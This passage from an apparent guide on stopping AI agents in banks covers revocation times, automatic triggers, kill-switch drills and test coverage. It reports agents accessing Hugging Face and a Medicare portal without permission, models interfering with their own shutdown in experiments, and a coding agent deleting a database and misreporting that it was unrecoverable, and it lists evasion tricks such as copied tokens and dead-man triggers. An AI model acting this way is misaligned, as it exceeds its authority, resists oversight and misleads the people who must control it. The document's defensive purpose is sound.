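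Knight also had an earlier chance to add such a limit. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend disaster recovery test, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider how to block wrong orders from any system. An overall limit would have worked whatever the cause, which matters even more for an AI agent because its mistakes are harder to list in advance.

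### Two incidents in 2026 with slow detection

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much the time to revoke can depend on when the clock starts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they connected it with Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role.

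OpenAI began revoking credentials on the day of the alert, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The response was quick measured from the alert, but it came ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials found in the investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so. The response was still useful inside OpenAI, where the agents had remained active until 19 July.

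Hugging Face was faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it around 11 July.

Even the date of detection can be disputed. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. A bank could record detection as the first sighting or as the moment when someone with the authority to act understood it. Only the second is useful for calculating the loss, because no one stops the agent before then.

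Detection took longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to date the access to between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives 18 June, possibly because of the time zone difference.

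OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The message went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems had not detected the access, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

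No kill switch could have prevented this access, because nobody knew about it before 12 August. Neither incident involved a bank, so they don't show how long a bank would take to notice false payments. Customers would complain about missing money, and staff would question accounts that don't balance. But a bank that assumes it will detect false payments within six minutes should have some evidence for that figure, just as it should for how quickly it can revoke access.

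### The case for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger removes the decision time. In the invented incident, the operator took four minutes to decide after the alert. If the alert had triggered the revocation, the gateways would have refused the agent at 6:50, which would have saved four minutes and 32,000 euros. The bank would have to fix the payment service first, because otherwise the agent could keep using it until 19:00.

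A trigger needs a signal that distinguishes a compromised agent from a busy one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests watching for sudden increases in calls, unusually large data requests and repeated refusals. These signals suit many agents, but a payment agent limited to 2 payments a minute cannot show a sudden increase, and false payments may cause no refusals. A jump in the number of changed account numbers would be a better signal for such an agent.

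*The Bureaucracy of Speed* simulates an automatic trigger. When an agent suddenly sped up to 12 operations per time step, its trust score fell below a threshold and the system revoked the agent without a human order. The agent completed about 2,951 unauthorised operations with a long-lived credential that nobody could cancel early, 108 when the system sent the revocation directly to every agent, and 16 with the preprint's own scheme. Direct sending allowed 108 because the agent kept working while the message was on its way.

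Counting operations also makes sense for a bank, because an agent that has sped up does more damage in the same ten seconds. But the simulated agent was detectable because it changed its pace, and a careful attacker would avoid that.

A system that waits for several bad readings before it acts is less likely to stop a healthy agent because of a single odd one. *IPEK* (2026), a study of trust between connected vehicles, describes a rule that revokes a vehicle only after three consecutive low scores, taken 50 seconds apart, so revocation comes at least 100 seconds after the first low score. The same rule would cost the invented bank about 13,000 euros in each real attack.

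### When a wrong stop does more harm

The main objection to automatic triggers is that they will sometimes stop a healthy agent. IT Brew notes that a shutdown can disrupt critical services that rely on the AI system. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a similar concern about agents whose termination would cause large economic losses. At the invented bank, failed payments would pile up, customers would be paid late, and clerks would have to take over the work.

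An attacker may also cause a wrong stop on purpose, using the kill switch to take legitimate agents out of service. Because of this risk, the AEGIS draft recommends stricter authorisation, such as confirmation from a senior person. It also requires that nothing delay the kill switch once someone has activated it. Both rules make sense, but the confirmation comes before the command, so AEGIS's clock would not include the minutes spent finding a senior person at night. The bank has to count those minutes as decision time.

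The bank can compare the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, C the cost of stopping a healthy agent, and L the loss that a stop would avoid if the agent is compromised. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C from wrong stops, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives the threshold:

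stop when p > C / (C + L)

Here, L includes only the loss the bank avoids by stopping the agent now instead of waiting for a person to check. Suppose the check takes four minutes, in which a compromised agent would send 32,000 euros, and a wrong stop costs 8,000 euros in overtime and late-payment charges. The threshold is 8,000 / (8,000 + 32,000), or 20 percent. If one in twelve past alerts was real, p is about 8 percent, so the operator should check before revoking the agent.

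If the check takes 30 minutes at night because nobody is at the desk, L rises to 240,000 euros and the threshold falls to about 3 percent, so the same alert should stop the agent automatically. A bank might therefore let people decide during the day and use automatic triggers at night, provided that its agents behave similarly at both times.

A cheaper stop also lowers the threshold. Under AEGIS's rules, a revoked identity never becomes active again, so recovering from a wrong stop requires a new identity and new permissions. A temporary block at the gateways is easier to undo. If blocking a healthy agent costs 1,000 euros, the threshold during the day is also about 3 percent. The bank could block the agent at once, have the operator check it, and revoke it only if the alert was real. The block covers only access paths through the gateways, so the payment service in the example would need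 its own block.

The formula requires estimates that a bank may not have. If one of twelve past alerts was real, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 percent to almost 40 percent. A wrong stop costs more when many agents stop together. Clerks might take over the work of one agent but not of fifty, and a faulty detector could stop all fifty in the same minute. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a certain loss with the same expected value. A bank that could not survive the huge loss should stop earlier than the formula suggests.

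Someone must also have the authority to stop the agent. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the firm's chief information officer should make that decision if the agent is part of purchased software. Knight's staff had no rule about when to disconnect their own router, so a bank that buys its agents has at least as much reason to settle this in advance. The rule should name a person for every hour of the day and state which alerts allow that person to stop the agent without asking anyone else.

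### Published targets

The few published targets for stopping agents carry little authority. AEGIS, a draft specification, has the strictest wording. It requires a kill-switch command to be enforced everywhere within 60 seconds and calls this limit "non-negotiable". But AEGIS Operations LLC publishes the specification itself, the April 2026 version was numbered 0.1, and the limit applies only to those who choose to claim compliance. For ordinary revocations, such as removing a single permission, the draft lets each firm set its own maximum time but requires the firm to publish it.

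AEGIS justifies the ceiling on the grounds that an agent that can keep operating for minutes after the command is ungoverned. This supports a short limit but doesn't explain the choice of 60 seconds. The same ceiling is unlikely to be right for both the invented bank and Knight. In 60 seconds, the bank's agent would send about 8,000 euros, well within the tolerance, whereas Knight would have lost about $10 million at its average rate.

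Two targets appear in articles on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In the article on understanding agents' plans, Tuhin Banerjee, a consultant, proposes that at least 99 percent of revocations take effect within 5 seconds of detection. An operator could hardly read the alert in that time, so meeting the target requires automatic triggers, which bring all the problems of wrong stops. The target also sets no time limit for the remaining 1 percent. Banerjee reports no measurements showing whether a firm can achieve it.

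Borah asks for "a tested revocation path measured in seconds" before an agent goes into production, but does not say how many seconds. Borah works at Akto, which sells security products for agents. Both articles are personal proposals, so a bank should not cite either as an Alliance standard.

Borah also argues that the time to revocation can serve as a proxy for a firm's whole agent security programme, because a firm can achieve a low figure only if it knows its agents, their owners and their permissions. The argument holds only if the figure covers all the firm's agents. A bank that times revocation for only the three agents it knows about can report 20 seconds and still have a fourth that it cannot stop.

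By late 2026, no named bank or other financial firm appears to have published a target time for revoking its AI agents, or a measured result. The reports of US banks reviewing their kill switches include no times. Banks may have internal figures that they prefer not to share, since an attacker could learn from a published time how long a compromised agent can keep working.

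## What a kill-switch test has to show

A bank that sets a revocation time objective still has to find out whether its kill switch can meet it. The consultancy Bain writes that an untested stop-and-rollback "is not a control; at best, it's a hope". But a test on a live payment system costs money and can go wrong, so it matters what the test adds to a careful design.

### Why an untested switch counts for little

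The claim rests on four premises:

1. A control is something the bank relies on when it decides how much an agent may do.
2. The bank should rely on a control only if it has evidence that the control works in the conditions of a real incident.
3. A kill switch is idle on normal days, so everyday work produces no such evidence.
4. Design reviews do not produce enough of it either.

The first premise matters because people may take more risk when they believe they can stop a system. In June 2025, new code crashed the part of Google Cloud that checks customers' requests. The engineers had built a "red-button" to turn that code off. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects they relied on it instead of a feature flag, the usual way to switch new code on gradually, and perhaps expected it to work faster than it did. According to the timeline in BTW Media's *One policy every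 region*, they found the cause within 10 minutes, but the switch was ready only after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out after about 40. A bank could make the mistake Congdon suspects by raising a payment agent's limits because the agent has a kill switch.

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 support the third premise. Its old order code had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using this code in 2003 and moved the counter in 2005, and the SEC found that nobody retested the code after the move. When one server ran the code again in 2012, it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Staff soon notice a broken payment limit because it regularly blocks payments, but they may not notice a broken stop function until they need it.

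The fourth premise is the weakest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has a kill switch for turning off misbehaving filter rules. Its staff had used the switch several times and had a written procedure for it. In December 2025 they first applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules, and a bug made the software return errors. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. According to Cloudflare (2025), the bug had been in the code for years, and a newer version written in a stricter programming language did not have it. The choice of language prevented a failure that repeated successful use of the switch had not revealed.

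A reviewer can also find some weaknesses on paper, such as a gateway that checks 60-minute tokens only locally. But a review cannot measure how long staff take to disable a static key or confirm that a gateway is receiving orders today. A fairer version of Bain's claim is that a bank should not give an agent more authority because of an untested kill switch.

Cloudflare's outage also supports the objection that a live test can break the service, since its staff were only trying to turn off an internal testing tool. The change reached the whole network within seconds, so they could not catch the error on a few servers first. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs algorithmic trading and remains part of UK law, guards against this risk by requiring that firms' yearly tests not affect live trading. The tests must check whether a firm's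 systems and controls, including the kill function, withstand twice the highest message and trade volumes of the past six months.

Some live testing is still useful. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), in which the UK's conduct regulator examined ten trading firms, counts small pilot trades in the live market as good practice for new algorithms. Neither document covers payment agents, but the same split between separate and live testing suits them. A bank can run its most dangerous tests in a separate environment and run small live drills with harmless payments, on a quiet morning when clerks are ready to take over. If even a small drill would cause an outage, using the kill switch during an attack would probably cause a worse one.

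### A stop that needs nothing from the agent

A drill on a well-behaved agent may also show little about a compromised one. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments. Tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) insert a request to stop into a recorded conversation and check whether the agent stops, delays or refuses. The result may help a bank choose a model, but it measures the agent's reply, and the bank needs a control that works regardless of that reply.

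No step in stopping the agent should therefore depend on its cooperation. The bank can check this by asking, for each step in its procedure, what would happen if the agent did the opposite of what the bank expects. If the agent is supposed to delete its token, the issuer has to revoke it instead. If the agent is supposed to name its sub-agents, the bank needs its own record of them. If the agent is supposed to disconnect after its current payment, the gateway has to refuse the next one.

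Once every step passes this check, a drill on a healthy agent is good evidence about those steps, because a gateway that refuses a revoked credential will refuse it from any agent. The drill is weaker evidence about what a compromised agent may have left behind. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent stops sending it a regular signal, so ending the agent triggers the task.

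Lu, who writes about testing AI systems before deployment, advises disabling such a trigger before stopping the agent. But a bank under attack cannot let the agent keep making payments while staff search for triggers. The bank can first block payments at the gateway, which leaves the agent's process and its signal running. Staff can then look for triggers, disable any they find, and end the process last.

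To test the search, the bank can write a dummy agent that misbehaves on purpose. The agent can be an ordinary program, without a language model, that retries refused calls, presents a copied token from a second machine, starts another process and plants a job that waits for the signal to end. Each of these actions should produce only a harmless record. The testers know what the program planted, so they can check whether the responders found all of it.

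### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Whether staff know who decides, whom to call and which systems the agent uses | Whether any gateway refuses the agent |
| Test environment | Whether the procedure works, even under faults too dangerous to create on live systems | Whether the live systems have the same settings, keys and caches |
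| Dummy agent in production | Whether the live gateways and issuer shut out a revoked agent | Access paths that only the real agent has |
| Live agent at a planned time | Whether each known path of the real agent closes, how fast, and whether clerks can take over | How long unprepared staff take |
| Unannounced live drill | How long staff take to decide and act when they are not expecting it | Situations the drill did not include |

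Discussion exercises are the cheapest tests. SecurityWeek describes one by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that assessed how participants would respond to an AI incident and share information about it. In-Q-Tel's *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. An hour's discussion could reveal that nobody has the authority to stop the payment agent at 3 a.m., or that only one engineer can disable the agent's key to the ledger. Such gaps are worth fixing before anyone runs a test on a live system.

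A test environment is the right place for heavy loads and destructive faults, but its results depend on how closely it resembles production. The FCA found that some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not seem to consider a wide range of market conditions, and that firms with purchased algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. When a bank buys an agent, the vendor's test environment also won't contain the bank's scheduler or ledger.

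The bank can test the kill switch in production by registering a harmless dummy agent with the same issuer as its real agents and sending its calls through the same gateways. The gateways must not have a special rule for the dummy agent, or the drill will test only that rule. Once the bank has automated this test, it can run it every day with little effort.

In an unannounced drill, an operator who believes the attack is real may do more than the drill requires, such as disabling an authorization server that healthy agents also use. A small control group should know about the drill, watch what the operator does and have an agreed way to call it off. Most agents probably don't need this kind of drill, but an agent that can move money at night does, because staff are prepared for the other four tests.

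### A full drill on the payment agent

Suppose the example bank plans a live drill for a Tuesday. The decision to revoke is set for 10:00, and the revocation time objective is 5 minutes. The bank has already shortened the payment gateway's cache and can block the agent's identity at the records gateway. The drill has nine steps.

1. List the agent's access paths and running work. The testers use the gateway logs, key store and scheduler as well as the agent's documentation, because a developer may never have documented a connection.
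2. Start harmless marked transactions. Clerks take over the genuine cases, and the agent receives prepared ones. Each payment moves one cent between two of the bank's own accounts and carries a drill reference. The agent also changes a test customer's record, makes marked ledger entries and puts three one-cent payments on the nightly list.
3. Confirm that every kind of transaction arrives. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues first showed that all 225 calls took effect before the revocation. Without this check, a call that was failing anyway looks like a successful stop.
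4. Decide, start the clock and issue the stop.
5. Time each stage, from the issuer's record to each gateway's refusal, using clocks that agree to within a second.
6. Look for effects in the receiving systems' records.
7. Check the sub-agent separately, and keep the drill open until the nightly job has run.
8. Let clerks run the fallback process, the manual work that replaces the agent.
9. Restore the service, then record the times, the failures and anything the testers could not check.

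The sixth step excludes the agent's own log because the agent may be wrong about what it did. Bain describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database and wrongly told the developer that the deletion could not be undone. The software that carries out the stop should not check its own work either. Lu assigns the check to an independent verifier whose criteria and records neither the agent nor that software can change. The verifier must not delay the stop, and it looks for anything still running afterward.

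The agent makes a payment only every 30 seconds, so its own payments could miss the moment of enforcement by up to 30 seconds. To measure it more closely, the testers run a small program on another machine that uses a copy of the agent's token to attempt a one-cent payment every second. This also simulates an attacker with a stolen token. The testers must protect the copy like any other live credential and confirm after the test that it no longer works.

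These are the invented results:

| Path | Last marked action | Where the testers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway | 10:00:45 | Payment system |
| Customer-records gateway | 10:01:10 | Change history of the test customer |
| Payee-lookup sub-agent | 10:01:20 | Access log of the payee directory |
| Older ledger system | 10:04:05 | Ledger entries |
| Nightly job | 02:00:10 the next day | Payment system |

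The drill failed because the scheduler had already copied one of the three listed payments into a batch file when the operator cleared the list at 10:03. That payment went out at 02:00:10 the next day, making the time to revoke 16 hours and 10 seconds. Finding the fault cost the bank one cent. If the testers had closed the drill at 10:05, the bank would have appeared to meet its objective with almost a minute to spare, and they would have recorded a pass.

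Before the drill, the bank should write down what counts as a pass. Backbase's *How do you secure AI banking agents?* (2026), a guide from a vendor of banking software, suggests timing a suspension drill against the bank's own target. Timing alone is not enough, because an agent's work can continue after the agent is suspended. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, uses a better criterion, that halting the agent "actually stops the ongoing work". The bank also needs to know whether the stop affected other agents. If the fraud team's agent, which should keep running, makes marked lookups throughout the drill, an interruption in them shows that the stop affected it too.

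### Adding faults one at a time

A drill under normal conditions shows little about whether the kill switch would work in an attack during an outage. The bank should repeat the drill with one fault, then with a different one. It can combine them once the kill switch has passed with each. If it starts with both and the drill fails, it won't know which fault caused the failure.

**An unreachable gateway.** The bank can use a firewall rule, as Liu and colleagues did, to block orders to the records gateway while agents' calls still get through. The gateway needs no special code for this, so the drill tests the same software with and without the fault. The console should show a missing confirmation, and the operator should then isolate the gateway or the agent's machine within the 5 minutes. If the console reports a complete revocation, the drill has failed, even if the agent made no further changes.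 A timer should remove the firewall rule in case the testers lose access. The testers then repeat the stop to confirm that the gateway has recovered.

**An identity-provider outage.** This fault occurred in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025. According to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025*, the outage hampered Google's own identity and access management, so services that relied on it could not get proper authorization. Google took about an hour to publish its first public status report, and BTW Media attributes the delay to the status system's dependence on the affected cloud. The bank can test this fault without shutting down its identity provider by cutting the connection to it from one operator's console and the gateways in the drill.

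The operator may then be unable to log in to the kill switch, because its console uses the same identity provider as everything else. After its December outage, Cloudflare listed better "break glass" access (emergency access that works when the usual systems fail) among its repairs. The bank needs a separate emergency login, and the drill should include finding and using it. If the password is in a safe on another floor, fetching it could take most of the 5 minutes.

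In an absent-approver test, the person who normally authorises a stop agrees in advance not to answer the phone. The testers time how long the operator takes to reach a deputy with enough authority, and count this as decision time. The EU trading rules require firms to test their contact procedures periodically for the same reason, including the procedures for outside trading hours.

Even a simple, clearly marked stop button can fail because nobody presses it, and checking its wiring would not reveal this problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

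### Partial stops and half-finished payments

In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, argues against having only a single red button. He recommends graduated controls that slow the agent, restrict its actions, put a person in the loop and finally stop it. The invented bank could limit its agent to one payment every five minutes, let it repair payments but not release them, or require a clerk to approve each release.

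Each of these uses a different mechanism, so each needs its own test. Passing the full-stop test does not show that the approval step holds back every payment. In several agent frameworks, a payment can get past the approval step if the agent requests two actions at once.

A partial stop can also be dangerous if it leaves the agent with the wrong permission. Suppose the bank withdraws a compromised agent's authority to pay but lets it keep editing customer records. The agent can still replace customers' account numbers with the attacker's, and the clerks who take over the payments will send the money there. When the bank suspects an attack, a partial stop should also block changes to any data the clerks will rely on.

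Both kinds of stop leave some cases half finished. The clerks need instructions for each state in which they may find a payment.

| State when the agent stops | What the clerk does | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| The account number has changed, but no payment has gone out | Checks the new number with the payee or restores the old one | The payment goes to a false account |
| The agent has sent the payment request and received no answer | Looks up the payment in the payment system before trying again | The bank pays twice |
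| The payment has gone out, but the case is still open | Closes the case after checking the payee | The bank pays twice |
| The payment is waiting on the nightly list | Removes it and reviews it as a new case | The payment goes out at 02:00 |

Letting the agent finish its current case would avoid some of this work and is reasonable for planned maintenance, but it gives a compromised agent more time. Testers can use marked payments to create all four states, then check whether clerks who did not prepare the cases handle them correctly.

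Trading firms have a similar problem. European Commission rules require a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately and identify the algorithm behind each order, but cancelling orders does not remove what the firm has already bought. If an algorithm is stopped after buying one share but before selling a related one, the firm still has a position that somebody must manage. The rules therefore also require arrangements for outstanding orders and positions, and the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A loan agent can leave similar work unfinished if it is stopped after telling a customer that a loan is approved but before paying it out.

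### Keeping the service running

Meghji warns that taking an AI system offline without a fallback in the middle of payments, fraud screening or collections is itself an operational incident. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?* frames the same concern as a question for banks: "Can we turn it off without taking down something we need?"

What a kill-switch test has to show depends on what happens to the work when the agent stops. Loan applications can usually wait a few hours, although customers may miss a house purchase or a supplier's deadline if the wait lasts days. Failed payments can't wait as long. Fraud screening is harder because every payment that arrives after the stop must either wait, which delays honest customers, or go through unchecked. An attacker might therefore try to trigger the kill switch to get fraudulent payments through.

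Where a service has to continue, Lu proposes that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. This suits fraud screening if the replacement is already running. The replacement could be simple rules, such as holding every large payment to a new payee until a person has reviewed it. For the payment agent, stopping first is better, because an hour's delay to repairs does less harm than an hour of false payments. Bain also suggests falling back to simpler rules or a person. A second AI agent is a poor fallback if it uses the same model or reads the same manipulated documents, since it could fail in the same way.

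The bank has to work out how much the fallback can handle. The invented agent repairs 120 payments an hour. If a clerk takes six minutes per payment, the bank needs 12 clerks to keep up. Four clerks can repair only 40 an hour, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour and reaches 240 payments after three hours.

The backlog remains when the agent restarts. The agent's limit of 2 payments a minute only just covers new cases, so the four clerks need another six hours to clear the old ones. Doubling the limit would clear them in two hours without the clerks, but it would also double the possible loss just when the bank has the least reason to trust the agent.

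At least some drills should run the fallback for half a working day, with the clerks who would do the work in a real incident. If the agent has repaired every payment for a year, some clerks may have forgotten how to do it or may no longer have access to the systems they need, and a ten-minute drill would not reveal these problems.

### Restoring the agent

Restoring service can cause a second failure. Cyber Security News reports that when Google's servers restarted in the largest affected region, their simultaneous requests overwhelmed a database. The region was impaired for up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, although the switch had finished rolling out after 40 minutes. An agent that returns to a backlog of 240 cases could similarly overload an older ledger system.

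The law gives banks little guidance on stopping and restarting agents. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The EU trading rules have a useful provision for a narrower case, which requires the system to disable an algorithm automatically after it has executed a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A bank should also name the person who may restart an agent, and it seems sensible to choose someone not responsible for the backlog.

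Lu requires that someone check the configuration and review anything the agent had saved, such as instructions or shared memory, before a restart. If an attacker planted an instruction in the agent's notes, restarting with those notes would repeat the incident. The investigators should copy the notes before anyone clears them.

The invented bank could then restore its agent in this order:

1. Give the agent new credentials and confirm that the old ones still fail.
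2. Connect the new identity to the kill switch, since a block on the old identity won't stop it.
3. Reopen one access path at a time and send marked transactions through each.
4. Release genuine payments with a clerk's approval, then without approval at half the normal rate.
5. Return to the normal rate once the payment system's records match the agent's cases.

The first two steps also matter in a drill. A careless restoration might simply undo the revocation, which would also revive a token an attacker had copied. The agent would appear to work normally, so the bank would have little reason to look for the problem.

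### How much a series of clean drills proves

Suppose the kill switch fails with probability p each time, where missing the revocation time objective also counts as a failure. If the drills are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | Schedule | Upper bound on the failure rate |
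|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every quarter for a year | 53% |
| 12 | Every month for a year | 22% |
| 59 | Every week for about 13 and a half months | 5% |

A kill switch that fails 53 percent of the time would still pass four drills in a row about once in twenty attempts. Four passes therefore cannot rule out a failure rate that high, although the actual rate may be far lower.

One failure in 12 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 22 to 34 percent, and the bank would need 93 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it down to 5 percent. The bank should fix the number of drills beforehand, as Liu and colleagues did with their 30 blocks. If it keeps running drills until the record looks good, the formula no longer gives a true 95 percent bound.

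Drills that share a mechanism are often not independent. Suppose 20 agents use the same service to send revocations to the gateways, and that service is broken on 5 percent of days. If the bank tests all 20 agents on one day, it has a 95 percent chance of 20 passes, because the service either works for all of them or for none. Entering 20 passes in the formula gives a bound of 14 percent, but the bank has observed the shared service only once, and the bound for one pass is 95 percent. If it tested one agent on each of 20 well-separated days, the chance of seeing no failure would fall to 36 percent.

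The bank can pool results from different agents to judge a part they share if the drills used the same version and settings, applied the same definition of a pass, and ran at times when the part's condition could have differed. It should keep drills with an injected fault separate from normal ones, and announced drills separate from unannounced ones. Passes by other agents are no evidence about parts that only the payment agent has, such as its ledger key and nightly list.

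The formula also assumes that failures occur at random, as when a message gets lost or an operator misses a call. Some defects, such as Cloudflare's bug, instead cause a failure every time in one situation and never in any other. Repeating an identical drill 59 times would miss such a defect, so the bank also has to vary the access path, the time of day and the fault.

Repeating the same drill leaves staff less time to test new situations, but the bank can use a different kind of test for each purpose. It can run an automated drill on a dummy agent every night and collect 59 results in two months, although a fault that lasts a week would affect seven results in a row. It can then use the few live drills it can run each year to cover situations it has not tried before.

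## Counting how many agents have a recent test

A kill-switch drill shows whether a bank can stop one agent as it was set up on that day. A bank with a hundred agents also has to know how many have passed such a drill, and how many of those results still apply. Recent test coverage is the share of production agents whose kill switch passed a defined test within a set period and has had no material change since:

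recent test coverage = production agents with a valid pass / all production agents

Both numbers leave room for interpretation, so the bank should write down its rules before it counts.

The denominator should include every agent that can act on live systems, whatever its owners call it. A "pilot" that can edit real customer records is a production agent, and so is a paused agent whose credentials still work. An agent without a kill switch should also be counted, because the firm has no tested way to stop it. The firm can remove a retired agent from the count once someone has confirmed that its old credentials no longer work.

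An agent should count as a pass in the numerator only if its drill met all the criteria the bank had set, on every access path. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, insists on testing in production, so a pass in a test environment wouldn't count by his standard.

A real incident can count as a test if the bank timed the stop and checked every path. In Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), half of the 54 respondents from the Middle East and Africa had tested their ability to cut off outside firms' access during a real incident, compared with 35 percent in North America.

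Only an agent's newest test result counts. An agent that passed in January and failed in February has no valid pass, even if the January test is still within the age limit. The invented bank accepts passes up to 90 days old, while the checklist in the Kiteworks report allows 12 months. An age limit is useful even for a bank that tracks changes, because the bank will miss some changes and its staff will forget parts of the procedure.

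### Four percentages from one set of records

The invented bank has 120 registered agents, of which 108 have a kill switch. Testers have tried 90 of those switches. In the past 90 days, 72 agents passed a kill-switch test, and 60 of those have not changed since. A scan of the bank's systems then finds 30 unregistered agents in production.

| What the bank counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
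| Kill switches that someone has ever tested | 90 / 108 | 83% |
| Registered agents that passed in the past 90 days | 72 / 120 | 60% |
| Registered agents that passed and have not changed since | 60 / 120 | 50% |
| The same, as a share of all known agents | 60 / 150 | 40% |

The 83 percent figure leaves out the 12 agents without a kill switch. It also counts a test from last year, or one that failed, the same as a pass from last week. Only the 40 percent figure fits the definition. A manager could report any of the four figures as "test coverage" in good faith, so the counts should always appear beside the percentage.

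The scan cut coverage from 50 to 40 percent by finding more agents, although the bank was just as able to stop its agents as before. A team judged only on this percentage therefore has a reason not to scan. Reporting newly found agents on a separate line weakens that incentive.

The scan has probably missed some agents too. The bank can estimate how many with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the scan found 110 agents, including 80 of the 120 on the register, or two-thirds. If it was equally good at finding unregistered agents, the 30 it found are two-thirds of 45, so the bank has about 165 agents and its coverage is 36 percent. The true total is likely to be higher, because unregistered agents, such as those running on a developer's own machine, may be harder for a scan to find.

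### How complete the registers are

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) lists three questions a firm should be able to answer: where its agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. Most of the evidence on whether firms can answer them comes from companies that sell tools for doing so.

WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 300 senior US executives, conducted in May and June 2026 for WitnessAI, which sells AI security software. Among the 70 percent whose organisations were using or piloting agents, 18 percent (about 38 people) said that all their agents were on a formal inventory and had security's approval.

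The standard is demanding. A firm that had registered 119 of its 120 agents would have to answer no, and so would a firm with a complete list that was still waiting for one approval. The survey suggests that few firms have a complete, approved register, but it doesn't show how many agents are missing from a typical one. It also covers pilots and firms outside banking.

In the same survey, 68 percent of top executives were fully confident that they could see which AI tools and agents were using company data, compared with 46 percent of vice presidents, whom WitnessAI describes as closer to deployment. Forty-seven percent of respondents said unsanctioned AI use occurs in IT and infrastructure, more than named any other department. If the IT department keeps the register of agents, some of its own may be missing from it.

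The Kiteworks survey found that 44 percent of organisations had included AI systems in their inventory of sensitive data. The question covered AI of every kind, and a firm could list its agents separately.

There is less evidence about banks alone. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked US bankers which kind of predictive AI posed the greatest governance and fairness risk, and 44 percent answered "all predictive models equally". Wolters Kluwer says this may mean that banks can't see their own models well enough to tell them apart, but that it may also be a considered opinion. A banker with a flawless inventory could easily hold that opinion.

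A bank can check its register of agents against records that exist for other reasons: the issuer's list of credentials, the gateway logs, and the finance department's invoices from model providers. The bank is still billed when an unregistered agent uses a commercial model.

### Which changes cancel a pass

A change is material if it could affect whether the kill switch stops the agent, or how quickly. Five kinds of change usually qualify.

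| Change | Why the old pass may no longer hold | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It may reach a system by a route the drill did not include | Marked calls through the tool, before and after a stop |
| New credential | The revocation procedure may leave it out | Revoke it, then try to use it |
| Changed gateway | It may cache permissions for longer or miss revocation orders | Stop a dummy agent that uses the gateway |
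| New sub-agent | It may hold its own credential and queue its own work | Stop the parent, then check the sub-agent |
| New model | It may use approvals, sub-agents and queues differently | Test the approval step and search for leftover work |

The bank has to word these rules carefully. An agent with five-minute tokens gets a new credential every five minutes, so a rule that cancels a test pass whenever the credential changes would cancel that agent's pass almost at once. Routine renewal under the same settings shouldn't cancel the pass, but a new static key or a longer token lifetime should.

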